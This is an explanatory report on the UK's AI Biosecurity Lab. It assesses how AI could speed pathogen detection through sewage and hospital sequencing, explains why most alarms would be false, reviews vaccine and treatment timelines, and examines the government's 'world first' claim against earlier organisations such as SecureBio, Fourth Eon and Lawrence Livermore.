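Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 such models on more than 58,000 viral sequences in *ViroBench*. In one set of tests, they held back whole genera (groups of closely related species) when training the classifier. In another, they trained it on older viruses and tested it on ones discovered later. The table compares BLAST with LucaVirus, the specialised model that identified viruses best in both sets of tests. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare categories as much weight as common ones.

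| Task | LucaVirus | BLAST |
|---|---|---|
| Placing viruses from unseen genera in the right groups | 75.9 | 47.7 |
| Placing more recently discovered viruses in the right groups | 64.9 | 41.2 |
| Predicting the host of viruses from unseen genera | 84.6 | 92.5 |
| Predicting the host of more recently discovered viruses | 54.8 | 65.6 |

LucaVirus was far better than the other tool at identifying what kind of virus a sequence came from, but worse at predicting what the virus infects. A health agency needs to know both, because a new virus that infects bats or tomatoes is much less urgent than one that infects people. It therefore makes sense to use both tools. The favourable scores warrant caution because LucaVirus may already have been trained on some of the "unseen" genera, and both tools did worse on recently discovered viruses, the part of the test most like a real emergency.

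Liu and colleagues trained METAGENE-1 on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequences from sewage. The model scored 93 out of 100 at identifying which reads came from human viruses, against 88 for the best competing model. But the researchers had identified the human viruses by matching them to existing databases. The test therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise known viruses from only 1,600 examples, but provides little evidence that it could recognise unknown ones. In a separate trial, METAGENE-1 was good at telling sewage sequences from human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters. A new virus would be harder to spot than a mouse gene, because it would look more like the other viruses in the sewage.

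AI could also predict what a sequence does. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Evo 2, a large model of DNA. Given one bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance and one ordinary gene, their best classifier would score the resistance gene higher 97.7% of the time. For genes that help bacteria cause disease, the figure was 83.3%. These are good results for a project that came out of a hackathon, and the classifiers take little compute to run.

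Viruses are a harder case. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations, and that specialised tools did better at some tasks. If the lab found a new virus, software could suggest that it might infect human cells, but scientists would have to confirm this through experiments and by monitoring patients.

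Software can also look for signs of engineering, such as genetic material from different organisms joined in ways that do not occur in nature. SecureBio has built and validated a system to do this, but its account includes no accuracy figures. Innocent explanations for these signs will be common. Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of the "HIV" in their sewage data came from harmless fragments that laboratories use as tools. In November 2025, SecureBio's network found an unusual mumps virus downstream of an international airport, and it turned out to match a vaccine used outside the United States.

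All of these uses need specialised models, but the lab's company support mostly covers general-purpose ones. These have already proved useful at the next step, human review. SecureBio's reviewers were struggling to keep up with the reads its software flagged. It now gives these reads to frontier models, with background notes, access to BLAST and clear rules for judging them. The models deal with the obvious cases, which has reduced the reviewers' work by about 80%. This is the most convincing evidence so far that the lab's credits could help with detection, because it comes from a working system. However, the figure doesn't measure how often the models dismiss something important. The lab could check this by adding known examples of unusual viruses to the queue.

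Language models can also analyse clinical notes and news. UKHSA already tracks calls to the NHS 111 helpline, GP consultations and emergency visits for unusual rises in symptoms. A model could add details from doctors' free-text notes and might flag, for instance, that three patients with unexplained pneumonia all worked on poultry farms. This could detect a rare but severe illness earlier than sewage sequencing would.

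Automated news monitoring is older than today's language models. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan but rated them only moderately serious. Better models might assess such reports more accurately. They would also have to detect when 20 articles repeat the same rumour, or a single event would look like many.

### Why most alarms would be false

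Real threats are rare, and this makes even an excellent test wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that one sample in 10,000 contains a real threat. The software catches 95% of threats (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of harmless samples (its specificity). Out of a million samples:

- 100 contain a threat, and the software flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the software wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

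Only 95 of the 1,095 alarms are right, or about 9%.

Such software would still be very useful. An alarm would raise the chance that a sample held a threat from one in 10,000 to about one in 12, which easily justifies another test. If a second test were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 90 of the 95 real threats and only one of the 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of confirmed alarms would then be right, but the two tests together would miss ten threats in every 100 instead of five. To keep the mistakes unrelated, the second test should use a new sample or a different method, because running the same software again on a contaminated sample would repeat the error.

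The same arithmetic makes some research results less impressive than they look. Half the examples in Guntoro and colleagues' tests were positive. A detector that correctly classified 92% of both the positive and the negative examples would do well on such a test, but if only one example in 10,000 were positive, only one in 870 of its alarms would be right. The lab should therefore test its tools on data in which threats are as rare as they are in practice, and publish the number of false alarms per week alongside the usual scores.

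The burden of false alarms depends on the source of the data. At a specificity of 99.9%, a network of 30 hospitals would produce only three or four false alarms a winter, which staff could easily investigate. Sewage monitoring is much harder because the software judges individual reads. SecureBio plans to sequence 80 billion pairs of reads a week, so wrongly flagging even one pair in a billion would create 80 false leads every week. Automated review would therefore save the most work in sewage monitoring.

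### What the UK already runs

UKHSA's main metagenomic programme is mSCAPE, the platform that collects sequencing results from NHS hospitals. UK Defence Innovation's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) listed this hospital testing among the successes of the government's biosecurity strategy. The clearest result is that hospitals get an answer in hours instead of days. The network is still small, and each site sent only about 19 samples a month over the winter of 2025–26. The government has not said that the programme has discovered a new threat, though few would have appeared in one winter.

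As a rough calculation for a larger network, suppose a new virus gives one infected person in 100 severe pneumonia, and hospitals sequence samples from one in ten of those patients. On average, the first sequenced case would come after about 1,000 infections. That is earlier than the 4,200 in the best sewage example with a billion reads, although some time would pass before the patient fell seriously ill. If only one infection in 1,000 were severe, the first sequenced case would come after about 10,000 infections, and sewage could well be quicker. Since nobody knows how severe the next virus will be, the country has good reason to run both hospital and sewage sequencing.

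Britain has mostly monitored sewage for specific organisms. Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early* described a UKHSA project to explore early warning of diseases such as mpox, West Nile virus and Lassa fever. UKHSA's chief data officer, Steven Riley, thought sewage monitoring showed "great promise as a cost-effective way" to detect emerging pathogens quickly. The lab could extend this work to organisms it does not already look for.

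The best-known British success in early detection also involved a named organism, and it required neither AI nor metagenomic sequencing. In 2022, UKHSA's routine sewage tests in London found a poliovirus that had descended from a vaccine used abroad and was spreading between people. Health officials offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine, and the UK reported no cases of paralysis.

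The Biosecurity Frontiers competition should produce more tools. UK Defence Innovation moved the expected start of contracts to October because so many teams had applied (*Biosecurity Frontiers*, 2026), so most of the results should arrive in 2027, when the lab may be choosing its first projects.

### Delays and other limits

Detection is less useful the longer results take to arrive. If infections doubled every four days, the 4,200 infections in the sewage example would grow to about 48,000 by the time a 14-day result came back, but only to about 7,100 if the result took three days. Cutting the delay would therefore help as much as a large increase in sequencing.

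SecureBio's system currently takes 14 days to go from collecting a sample to a usable result. Its fastest result by March 2026 took seven days, for a measles sample. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the turnaround to three days within a year, expand its swab collection and test its methods. SecureBio says the grant pays only for detection and does not restrict what it can publish about OpenAI's models.

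SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from quicker transport, automated sample preparation and better data processing rather than new research. Its laboratory could already handle more than 80 samples a week, but it has been running well below that because sequencing supplies cost so much. Free use of AI models will not help the UK lab transport samples faster or pay for these supplies. The $17.2 million grant is a useful benchmark for the UK lab's funding. It is about £13 million, or nearly two-thirds of the UK lab's yearly public money over the same five years, and SecureBio thinks protecting a whole country would take far more.

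Data will be another constraint, especially at first. Using British patient records requires permissions that the lab does not yet have, and even sewage contains human DNA. The lab could start with public data instead. SecureBio and its partners have released 1.3 trillion sequencing reads from American sewage, enough to build and compare a first set of tools. The lab would then have to retest them on British samples, because sewers and laboratory methods differ so much, and a sequence that is unusual in American sewage may be common in British sewage.

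Human decisions can take longer than any of this. The first of the related poliovirus samples in London dated from February 2022. UKHSA told the public in June, and the decision to offer boosters came in August, six months after that first sample. Officials had good reason to hesitate at first, because a single sample might have come from one recently vaccinated traveller, and only later samples showed that the virus was spreading. They would have had less time to decide if the virus had spread faster.

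Agreeing on the response beforehand would save some of that time. An alarm with a 9% chance of being right is enough to justify collecting a second sample that day, but not warning the public. A confirmed sequence from a second site might justify alerting hospitals. If the lab's software gave a well-calibrated probability with each alarm, UKHSA could decide in advance how to respond to each level of probability.

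## How could AI speed up vaccines and treatments?

AI can cut the time needed to design a vaccine from months to weeks, and perhaps to days, but it has done much less to shorten human trials, which take far longer than design in an emergency. The Cabinet Office wants the lab to accelerate the "discovery, development and testing" of countermeasures. Of these, AI has had its best results so far in discovery. Faster testing could save more time, but it also depends on volunteers, hospitals and regulators, which model credits can't provide.

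### From a genome to a product in use

Work on a new pathogen usually begins with its genome, its full set of genetic instructions. Scientists use the genome to choose a target, often a protein that the pathogen needs to enter human cells. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version of the target, called an antigen, so that the body learns to recognise the real one. A treatment acts on the target directly. It may be a small molecule, the kind of drug that often comes as a pill, or an antibody, a protein that attaches to the target and blocks it.

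Researchers test candidates in cells and then in animals, looking for signs of harm as well as protection. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase III tests whether the product works in a much larger group, usually against a placebo. Meanwhile, the developer has to work out how to manufacture the product reliably. A regulator reviews the evidence, and health services then buy the product and get it to patients.

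The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, worked with the consultancy McKinsey to study how long vaccine development takes. According to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), no stage traditionally took much less than a year. Phase III trials typically took 26 to 48 months, and regulatory filing and review took another 12. The fastest vaccine development before COVID-19 took four years, according to GloPID-R's *The need for speed*.

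The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took 326 days from the release of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to British authorisation on 2 December. Moderna's took 342 days to reach American authorisation. The table divides both periods into stages, using the dates in CEPI's study. Its last column shows how long the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine would have taken if that stage alone had taken half as long.

| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech, days | Moderna, days | Pfizer-BioNTech total with this stage halved |
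|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to first volunteer | 103 | 65 | 275 |
| First volunteer to start of Phase III | 95 | 133 | 279 |
| Start of Phase III to first authorisation | 128 | 144 | 262 |
| Whole path | 326 | 342 | 163, if every stage were halved |

The companies saved years mainly by doing steps at the same time. They combined trial phases, sent data to regulators as it came in, and began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments covered much of the financial risk. CEPI also found that developers cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

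### What faster design would save

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). If an AI model had designed it instantly, the vaccine would have taken about 340 days instead of 342. If Pfizer and BioNTech had reached Phase III on the day the genome came out, they would still have needed 128 days.

Phase III is slow because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Suppose a trial gives 15,000 people a vaccine and 15,000 a placebo, and needs 150 illnesses in the placebo group for a clear answer. That takes two months after everyone has joined if 0.5% of the placebo group fall ill each month, but ten months if only 0.1% do. Better forecasts of where a disease is about to spread can therefore save researchers a lot of time. AstraZeneca used predicted case numbers when it chose Brazil and South Africa for its COVID-19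 trials.

AI made a bigger difference to the COVID-19 timeline by speeding up the checking of trial data. Before analysing a trial, statisticians have to find and correct errors in the records, which typically takes three to six weeks. Pfizer used an AI-based system that checked data continuously, and finished this work 22 hours after the last cases were entered. By CEPI's figures, that saved between 20 and 41 days, at least 13 times as long as Moderna's entire design step.

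The 36-hour figure is a little misleading, though, because the design drew on years of research into the related viruses behind SARS and MERS. Scientists already knew which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. For an unfamiliar family of viruses, design could take months, and AI could save much more time.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 countries endorsed it at their 2021 summit in Cornwall, and others have extended it to tests and treatments. A COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*. A vaccine actually arrived in December, after almost 70 million cases.

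Under the plan, developers spend about five weeks adapting an existing prototype vaccine to the new virus, then about eight weeks testing it in a quickly growing group of volunteers. Regulators then take about a week to authorise it for the people at highest risk.

This schedule leaves no time to finish a Phase III trial. Regulators would authorise the vaccine because it was safe in the volunteers and produced a strong immune response, before anyone had shown that it prevented disease. That evidence would come later, as more people received the vaccine. CEPI estimated that if regulators required a completed Phase III trial first, even a well-organised effort would take 250 to 300 days.

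China did something similar in 2020. On 22 July, it authorised a vaccine from the state company Sinopharm based on evidence of safety and immune response. This was 133 days before Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not list Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use until May 2021.

Early authorisation also leaves more doubt about safety. If 3,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. That risk might be acceptable for a nurse treating patients with a deadly virus, but much less so for a healthy child in a town with no cases. CEPI itself wrote that countries should pursue the goal only with the right safeguards.

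Five things have to exist before the outbreak:

- prototype vaccines for representative viruses from the most dangerous families;
- trial networks with staff, protocols and laboratories ready to start;
- early signs in the immune system that predict protection, so researchers need not wait the usual 14 to 21 days for a full response;
- factories that can switch to a new vaccine within days;
- surveillance good enough to identify and describe the pathogen quickly.

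The 100 days start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat, as CEPI's director of strategy stressed in Lucera (2026), *From pandemic to preparedness*. The lab's detection work could therefore save as many lives as its vaccine work, even if earlier detection didn't shorten the 100 days.

In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again, most steeply for treatments. The United States had closed its antiviral research centres, and most candidate treatments were stuck at an early stage.

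### A test of the plan in 2026

This year's Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak has tested the plan. When the WHO declared an emergency on 17 May, the virus had no approved vaccine, but scientists had studied its relatives for more than a decade. Early in the outbreak, CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that new vaccines were unlikely to be ready in 100 days because too much of the preparation was missing.

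The early steps went quickly. The Serum Institute of India, which manufactures the University of Oxford's vaccine candidate, produced trial doses within two weeks of receiving the materials. Oxford's vaccine reached its first volunteer within 12 weeks, and Moderna's within 13.

But on day 100 both were still in Phase I. On 30 November (day 197), Oxford's vaccine entered a trial of whether it prevents disease, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Pfizer and BioNTech had started Phase III on day 198, counted from the genome's release rather than from an emergency declaration. By 30 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

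The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses, so a shortage doesn't explain the wait. In August, CEPI described other problems. Researchers could not quickly measure immune responses to this virus, and at first they had little access to the animal tests they needed. Laboratories held useful samples from Ebola survivors, but moving them required international agreements that nobody had negotiated in advance. The outbreak was also in a region with more than 100 armed groups.

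CEPI had access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind during the outbreak, but its account of the first 100 days does not mention AI. The account credits the speed to existing vaccine technology, earlier Ebola research and networks that were ready to start. Drafting an agreement for moving samples could have taken a language model minutes, but two governments would still have had to sign it.

Researchers also tried an older vaccine, Ervebo, which protects against a different Ebola virus. WHO's advisers did not favour it in May, but changed their minds at the end of July after new data suggested it might offer some protection against Bundibugyo. It went into the same trial in October, well before the new vaccines. If AI had helped researchers find and interpret that evidence sooner, that might have saved more time than designing a new vaccine faster.

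### What AI can do before human trials

Systems such as AlphaFold can predict the shape of an antigen, which antibodies recognise. Many viral proteins change shape when they meet a cell, so vaccine designers try to lock the antigen into the form that gives the best protection. AI models can suggest small changes that make the antigen more stable and rank thousands of options, so the laboratory has to make only the most promising.

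The best recent figures are for arenaviruses, a family that includes the viruses behind Lassa fever in West Africa and Junín virus in Argentina. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* reports that a team took three months to design a stable antigen for Lassa, but only three weeks for Junín. The team now has designs for 15 arenaviruses. Tim Endy, who leads CEPI's work on unknown diseases, expects that designs for a new arenavirus would take days or hours.

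Saving ten weeks would be a large gain in a 100-day plan. But part of the saving came from what the team had learned about Lassa, and CEPI did not report how much came from AI. Most of these antigens are still only computer designs. Researchers are testing several of the Lassa antigens in vaccines, but CEPI reported no results in humans.

CEPI's scientists used AI to design antigens for future strains of H5N1 bird flu as well as the current one, because the strain that now kills birds is probably not the one that would cause a human pandemic. If their predictions are right, manufacturers could prepare a vaccine before the dangerous strain exists. Even if the predictions are wrong, the vaccine might protect a little, but nobody can check this properly until the virus changes.

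Laboratory evidence is stronger for simpler tasks, such as the GPT-6 models' design of proteins that bind to a target. Binding is a necessary step towards an antibody-like treatment, but a treatment must also survive in the body, reach the right tissue and do no serious harm. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, another OpenAI partner, plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up screening of altered enzymes for possible treatments.

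Reusing an existing drug is often faster than designing a new one, because doctors already know its main side effects. AI can search the scientific literature for drugs that act on a similar target, or predict which known molecules will fit a new protein. But it can only choose from drugs that companies have kept developing. In January, the Secretariat counted remdesivir among the antiviral candidates that had dropped out of the pandemic pipeline, but by summer doctors were testing it against Bundibugyo virus.

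That trial is an encouraging sign of how quickly researchers can test treatments when hospitals are ready. It compares remdesivir and an antibody called MBP134, and enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the outbreak was declared, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). No randomised trial of Ebola treatments had started or recruited so fast before.

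### Paperwork and factories

Before a trial can begin, its organisers have to write a protocol, the detailed plan that regulators and ethics committees approve. CEPI and the health organisation PATH tested whether AI products could speed this up. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes how ten companies applied and a panel of experts chose a shortlist. The finalists then had to produce a protocol, a consent form and one other document for the same imaginary outbreak.

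Several products sped up first drafts, but some drafts still needed a lot of expert work. CEPI and PATH gave no figure for the time saved but hope to measure it in a pilot. A good draft helps only if it shortens the wait for approval, and reviewers may take longer than usual if they have to look for subtle mistakes in polished text.

There is less evidence on manufacturing. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that CEPI wants to build AI into regional vaccine production, but still counts better manufacturing processes among the unsolved problems. AI could help engineers find good production settings in fewer experiments, or notice a failing batch sooner. The quickest gains during COVID-19 came from simpler measures. BioNTech adapted a facility it had built for cancer treatments and made its first trial batches within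 a week, and Moderna moved its factory to three shifts a day, seven days a week.

### How far AI-designed drugs have come

The AI-designed drug rentosertib is now in a Phase III trial for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Although the drug is unrelated to biosecurity, it is the best available test of whether an AI-designed medicine can get through the whole development process.

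The evidence so far comes from a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reported that after 12 weeks this amount had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. Several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring.

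A difference of almost 119 millilitres is promising for a disease in which lung function normally declines. But the trial divided 71 patients between placebo and several doses, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a drug that people might take for years. The result shows that AI can produce a molecule worth testing further, and Phase III will show whether it works.

Insilico dosed the first Phase III patient on 9 September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients will know who gets which. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) called the design "surprisingly traditional". Because the comparison lasts 52 weeks, the results cannot come before September 2027. In Insilico's announcement of the first dose, the lead investigator expected approval to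 take three to four years if things went well.

Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Clinical Research News that the company's record times for getting from nothing to a drug candidate were 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". But Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped Phase IIb in China and went straight to Phase III. This saves time if the drug works, but a large trial then rests on less evidence.

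A drug for an acute infection could get through trials faster, because patients recover or die within weeks and don't have to be followed for a year. Rentosertib's timetable is therefore a poor guide to how long an emergency trial would take. It does show that a drug designed with AI still has to go through every later step of development.

### What the medicines regulator will do

The Cabinet Office did not say what the MHRA's work with the lab on health emergencies and AI-designed medicines would involve.

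The most useful preparation for emergencies would be to decide in advance what evidence is enough. The MHRA reviewed Pfizer's COVID-19 data as the company produced it, which helped to cut the final review to less than a month. The 100-day plan allows one week for that review. To meet that deadline, the regulator would already have to know what level of immune response would justify emergency use, and how far it could rely on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. CEPI thought setting the level of immune response was among the harder problems. The regulator has reason to think it can settle how far to rely on earlier data, since Moderna's vaccine for the Omicron variant took only nine weeks from the change of strain to approval.

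The lab could analyse past trials to find which early immune signals predict protection. It could also run rehearsals in which the MHRA receives a realistic application for an imaginary vaccine, with some flaws hidden in it, and has a week to respond.

The rules on AI-designed medicines are partly settled. MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) sets out the regulator's duty to make sure that medicines meet standards of safety, quality and effectiveness. A molecule designed by AI has to meet the same standards as one found by a chemist, and a computer prediction alone is not enough to get either licensed.

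It is still unclear how much an AI prediction can count as part of the evidence about a drug. For example, could a developer do fewer animal tests if a model predicts that the drug will not damage the liver? In June, the MHRA (2026) announced a "sandbox" to investigate this. Companies and regulators will use this controlled programme to try up to five AI approaches that predict how medicines behave in the body and whether they might cause harm. The MHRA wants to learn how reliable such tools are before it relies on them.

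Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) reported that organisations have until 22 December to send the regulator evidence on how to validate AI models, who can get the data and which rules stand in the way. The MHRA is therefore unlikely to settle its expectations before 2027, when the lab may be starting work, which is good timing if the lab wants to influence them.

Other changes could matter as much to the lab's partners. Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou (2026), in *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation*, described the largest package of British clinical trial reforms in more than 20 years. Marshall (2026), in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*, reported that the MHRA promised in October to use AI to spot safety problems with medicines earlier. Earlier detection would be especially valuable for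 a vaccine authorised after 100 days, because its rarer side effects would appear only once many people had received it.

The lab will be in the awkward position of advising on the rules for AI-designed medicines while helping to design some. The MHRA will need the lab's expertise, but someone else should probably judge any product the lab has worked on.

### Will AI shorten the whole path?

Optimists can point out that AI helps at almost every stage, so many modest savings could add up. *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes CEPI's planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which would link genetic surveillance, vaccine design, trial data and regulatory documents in one system. If such a system had halved the length of every stage of the Pfizer-BioNTech timeline, the vaccine would have arrived after 163 days, in June 2020. No one has shown savings on that scale across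 a whole project, and CEPI has not yet built the system.

AI may help more by finding better candidates than by finding them faster. The MHRA says about 90% of drugs fail during development. If each candidate has a 10% chance of success and the chances are independent, a funder needs 22 candidates for a 90% chance that at least one works. If AI raised the success rate to 20%, the funder would need only 11. Halving the number of candidates could matter a great deal in an outbreak, when hospitals can run only a few trials at once. But we will need many completed trials to know whether AI-designed candidates fail less often.

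Sceptics argue that the slowest steps are physical or political. People take time to develop immunity. Trials need patients, factories need materials, and somebody has to pay before anyone knows whether the product works. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. Money was short even in this year's Ebola outbreak. By late August, donors had paid out $333 million of the $518 million that African countries and the WHO had requested.

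An authorised vaccine must also be bought, made and delivered. During COVID-19, the international scheme to share vaccines with poorer countries lacked money for early orders, and export bans held up its supplies. An AI-designed vaccine would face the same problems. Even if MHRA experts could approve a vaccine in a week, it would be of little use to Britain if the government had not reserved a factory to make it.

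On present evidence, the sceptics are right that AI saves little time during an outbreak, but the optimists have a good case for using it beforehand. Between outbreaks, when a few months' delay does no harm, AI can build a library of vaccine designs for whole families of viruses, and the lab's large allowance of model credits suits that work well. The designs will save time in an emergency only if partners have already tested some of them in animals and people. The lab would therefore do better to take one or two prototypes as far as Phase I than to publish hundreds of untested designs, even though the trials would use cash.

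## Is it the world's first AI biosecurity organisation?

The lab is not literally the world's first AI biosecurity organisation. At least two organisations devoted to using AI for biosecurity were already operating in 2025: Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and Valthos, a New York software company. The lab may still be the first independent non-profit that a national government has set up for this purpose, but the government's claim was much broader.

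### What the government and the press said

The Cabinet Office wrote that the lab will be "the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation". HM Treasury shortened this to "a world-first AI Biosecurity Lab" and did not explain what the lab would be first at.

Some reporters then loosened the wording. The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026) called the lab "a world's first biosecurity lab" in its opening sentence, which is a different claim from the one in its headline. In China, the headline of 杨 (2026), *英国设立全球首个 AI 生物安全实验室 AIBL，总投入 3 亿英镑*, called it the world's first AI biosecurity laboratory, although the article itself kept closer to the Cabinet Office's phrase.

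Both of The News International's versions are wrong, because Liverpool had an AI-powered laboratory for infectious diseases almost seven weeks earlier. Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *UK’s first high-security robotic AI lab opens at LSTM* (2026) describes a £20 million facility, officially opened on 7 September, where researchers use robots, AI and lab-grown human tissue to look for drugs and vaccines. iiCON's *Britain launches first terror-proof, high-security robotics lab to fight the next pandemic* presents it as a defence against pandemics.

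Britain had biosecurity laboratories well before October 2026. Scientists at Porton Down have worked on defences against biological weapons since the 1940s. The UK government also has a formal category of National Biosecurity Centres, which must have high-containment laboratories and be owned and operated by the government. The AI Biosecurity Lab would not qualify because it will be independent.

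### What would count as being first

The word "dedicated" matters most in the Cabinet Office's claim because it limits the rivals to organisations that do little besides AI biosecurity work. Without it, the many institutions that had used AI in biosecurity work would also count.

"AI biosecurity" is also ambiguous. It could mean protecting against biological threats that AI makes worse, or using AI to protect against biological threats of any kind. The second is the fairer reading of the claim, because that is mainly what the lab will do.

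Four other features could set the lab apart: a national government is founding it, it will do its own research and build its own tools, it will be a non-profit, and it will be fairly large. The Cabinet Office mentioned all four in its announcement, but not in the claim itself. They are still worth testing because officials may have had something like them in mind.

### Private organisations that were there earlier

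Fourth Eon is the clearest counterexample, because it is dedicated to AI biosecurity. The chemist Gary Abel founded it in 2025 as "a research organization focused on adapting AI to improve biosecurity safeguards", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gary Abel, PhD*.

Fourth Eon focuses on function-based screening, which means it wants to predict what an ordered sequence of synthetic DNA would do. Ordinary screening software compares the order with sequences already known to be dangerous, so it can miss an unfamiliar new design. Gary Abel's mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, says possible projects include studying what AI models have learned about the properties of proteins, and building AI agents that run several biological analysis tools on an unknown sequence and combine the results into a risk assessment.

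British officials had a good chance of knowing about this work, because OpenAI supports Fourth Eon through Rosalind Biodefense, the programme the lab will use.

Fourth Eon's work falls mostly under prevention, whereas the lab will start with detection and countermeasures. It is also unclear whether Fourth Eon is a non-profit. These differences could support a narrower claim, but not the claim as written, which covers any dedicated organisation and any part of biosecurity.

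Valthos does work closer to the lab's. *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025) reported on 24 October 2025, a year to the day before the UK's announcement, that the company had come out of secrecy with $30 million from OpenAI and two investment firms. Valthos is developing AI tools to defend against biological attacks, especially ones that AI might make easier. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, said that deterring an attack depended on knowing when it was happening and updating countermeasures, which is close to the lab's two initial tasks. Valthos is a business, which could be a defence of the Cabinet Office's claim, but "organisation" ordinarily includes businesses.

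The older non-profits are weaker counterexamples, because AI is only part of what they do or hardly features at all. SecureDNA offers free screening of DNA orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes its system, which lets a manufacturer check an order while keeping the customer's sequence private. The system relies much more on cryptography and a list of hazards than on AI, and the paper's co-authors include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, who helped invent RSA encryption. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which began work in Geneva in 2024, also concentrates on DNA screening and international standards for it.

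SecureBio, the American non-profit behind the sewage network and the virology test, is a harder case. Its detection and AI-testing teams together do much of what one would expect of an AI biosecurity organisation. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that the AI team tripled its staff in 2025, won a research contract from the US government's AI testing centre and joined a contract to provide biological tests for the EU's AI Office.

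Still, SecureBio as a whole isn't dedicated to AI. It helped create SecureDNA, and it has worked on protective equipment and on ultraviolet light that makes indoor air safer. It calls the development of new vaccines and treatments "extremely expensive and unacceptably slow", and prefers defences that stop people from catching a disease. The UK lab is betting that AI can make that development cheaper and faster, so it would add something to the field even if SecureBio counted as the first organisation in it.

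### Government programmes that were there earlier

The closest government precedent is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, which is best known for designing nuclear weapons. Its Bioresilience Incubator combines AI, supercomputers and laboratory experiments to identify and counter biological threats. In a job advertisement, *Deputy Principal Associate Director for Mission/Director of Bioresilience Incubator*, LLNL lists early warning of unknown threats and faster development and testing of countermeasures among the incubator's uses. The Cabinet Office gave the UK lab almost exactly the same two tasks.

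Some of this work is several years old. LLNL's *Accelerating Drug Design with GUIDE* (2024) describes a programme, set up at the request of the US Department of Defense, that uses machine learning and simulation to design antibodies against viruses. GUIDE was paying outside companies by 2022. GeekWire reported that one of them, A-Alpha Bio, had measured interactions between almost 10 million pairs of antibodies and antigens, which gave the programme's AI models much more data to learn from. LLNL also claimed a first, calling GUIDE "first-of-its-kind".

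LLNL also has a Center for Predictive Bioresilience, whose sole purpose is to design treatments for emerging biological threats with high-performance computing. The center's *Available Resources* lists liquid-handling robots, cell-sorting machines and a system under development to produce AI training data at very high speed. The UK lab may have to ask its partners for all of this equipment.

In August 2024 the US government added a supercomputer at Livermore solely for biological defence. The Department of Defense's *DOD Introduces New Supercomputer Focused on Biodefense Capabilities* describes its use for large simulations and AI-based modelling to support surveillance, study threats and develop countermeasures.

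The best defence of the British claim against Livermore is that none of these is a separate organisation. The incubator is a portfolio of projects inside a national laboratory, and the laboratory's senior managers sit on its board. It is also not strictly dedicated to AI and biosecurity, since its projects extend to biological manufacturing and its director must help with work on other weapons of mass destruction when needed.

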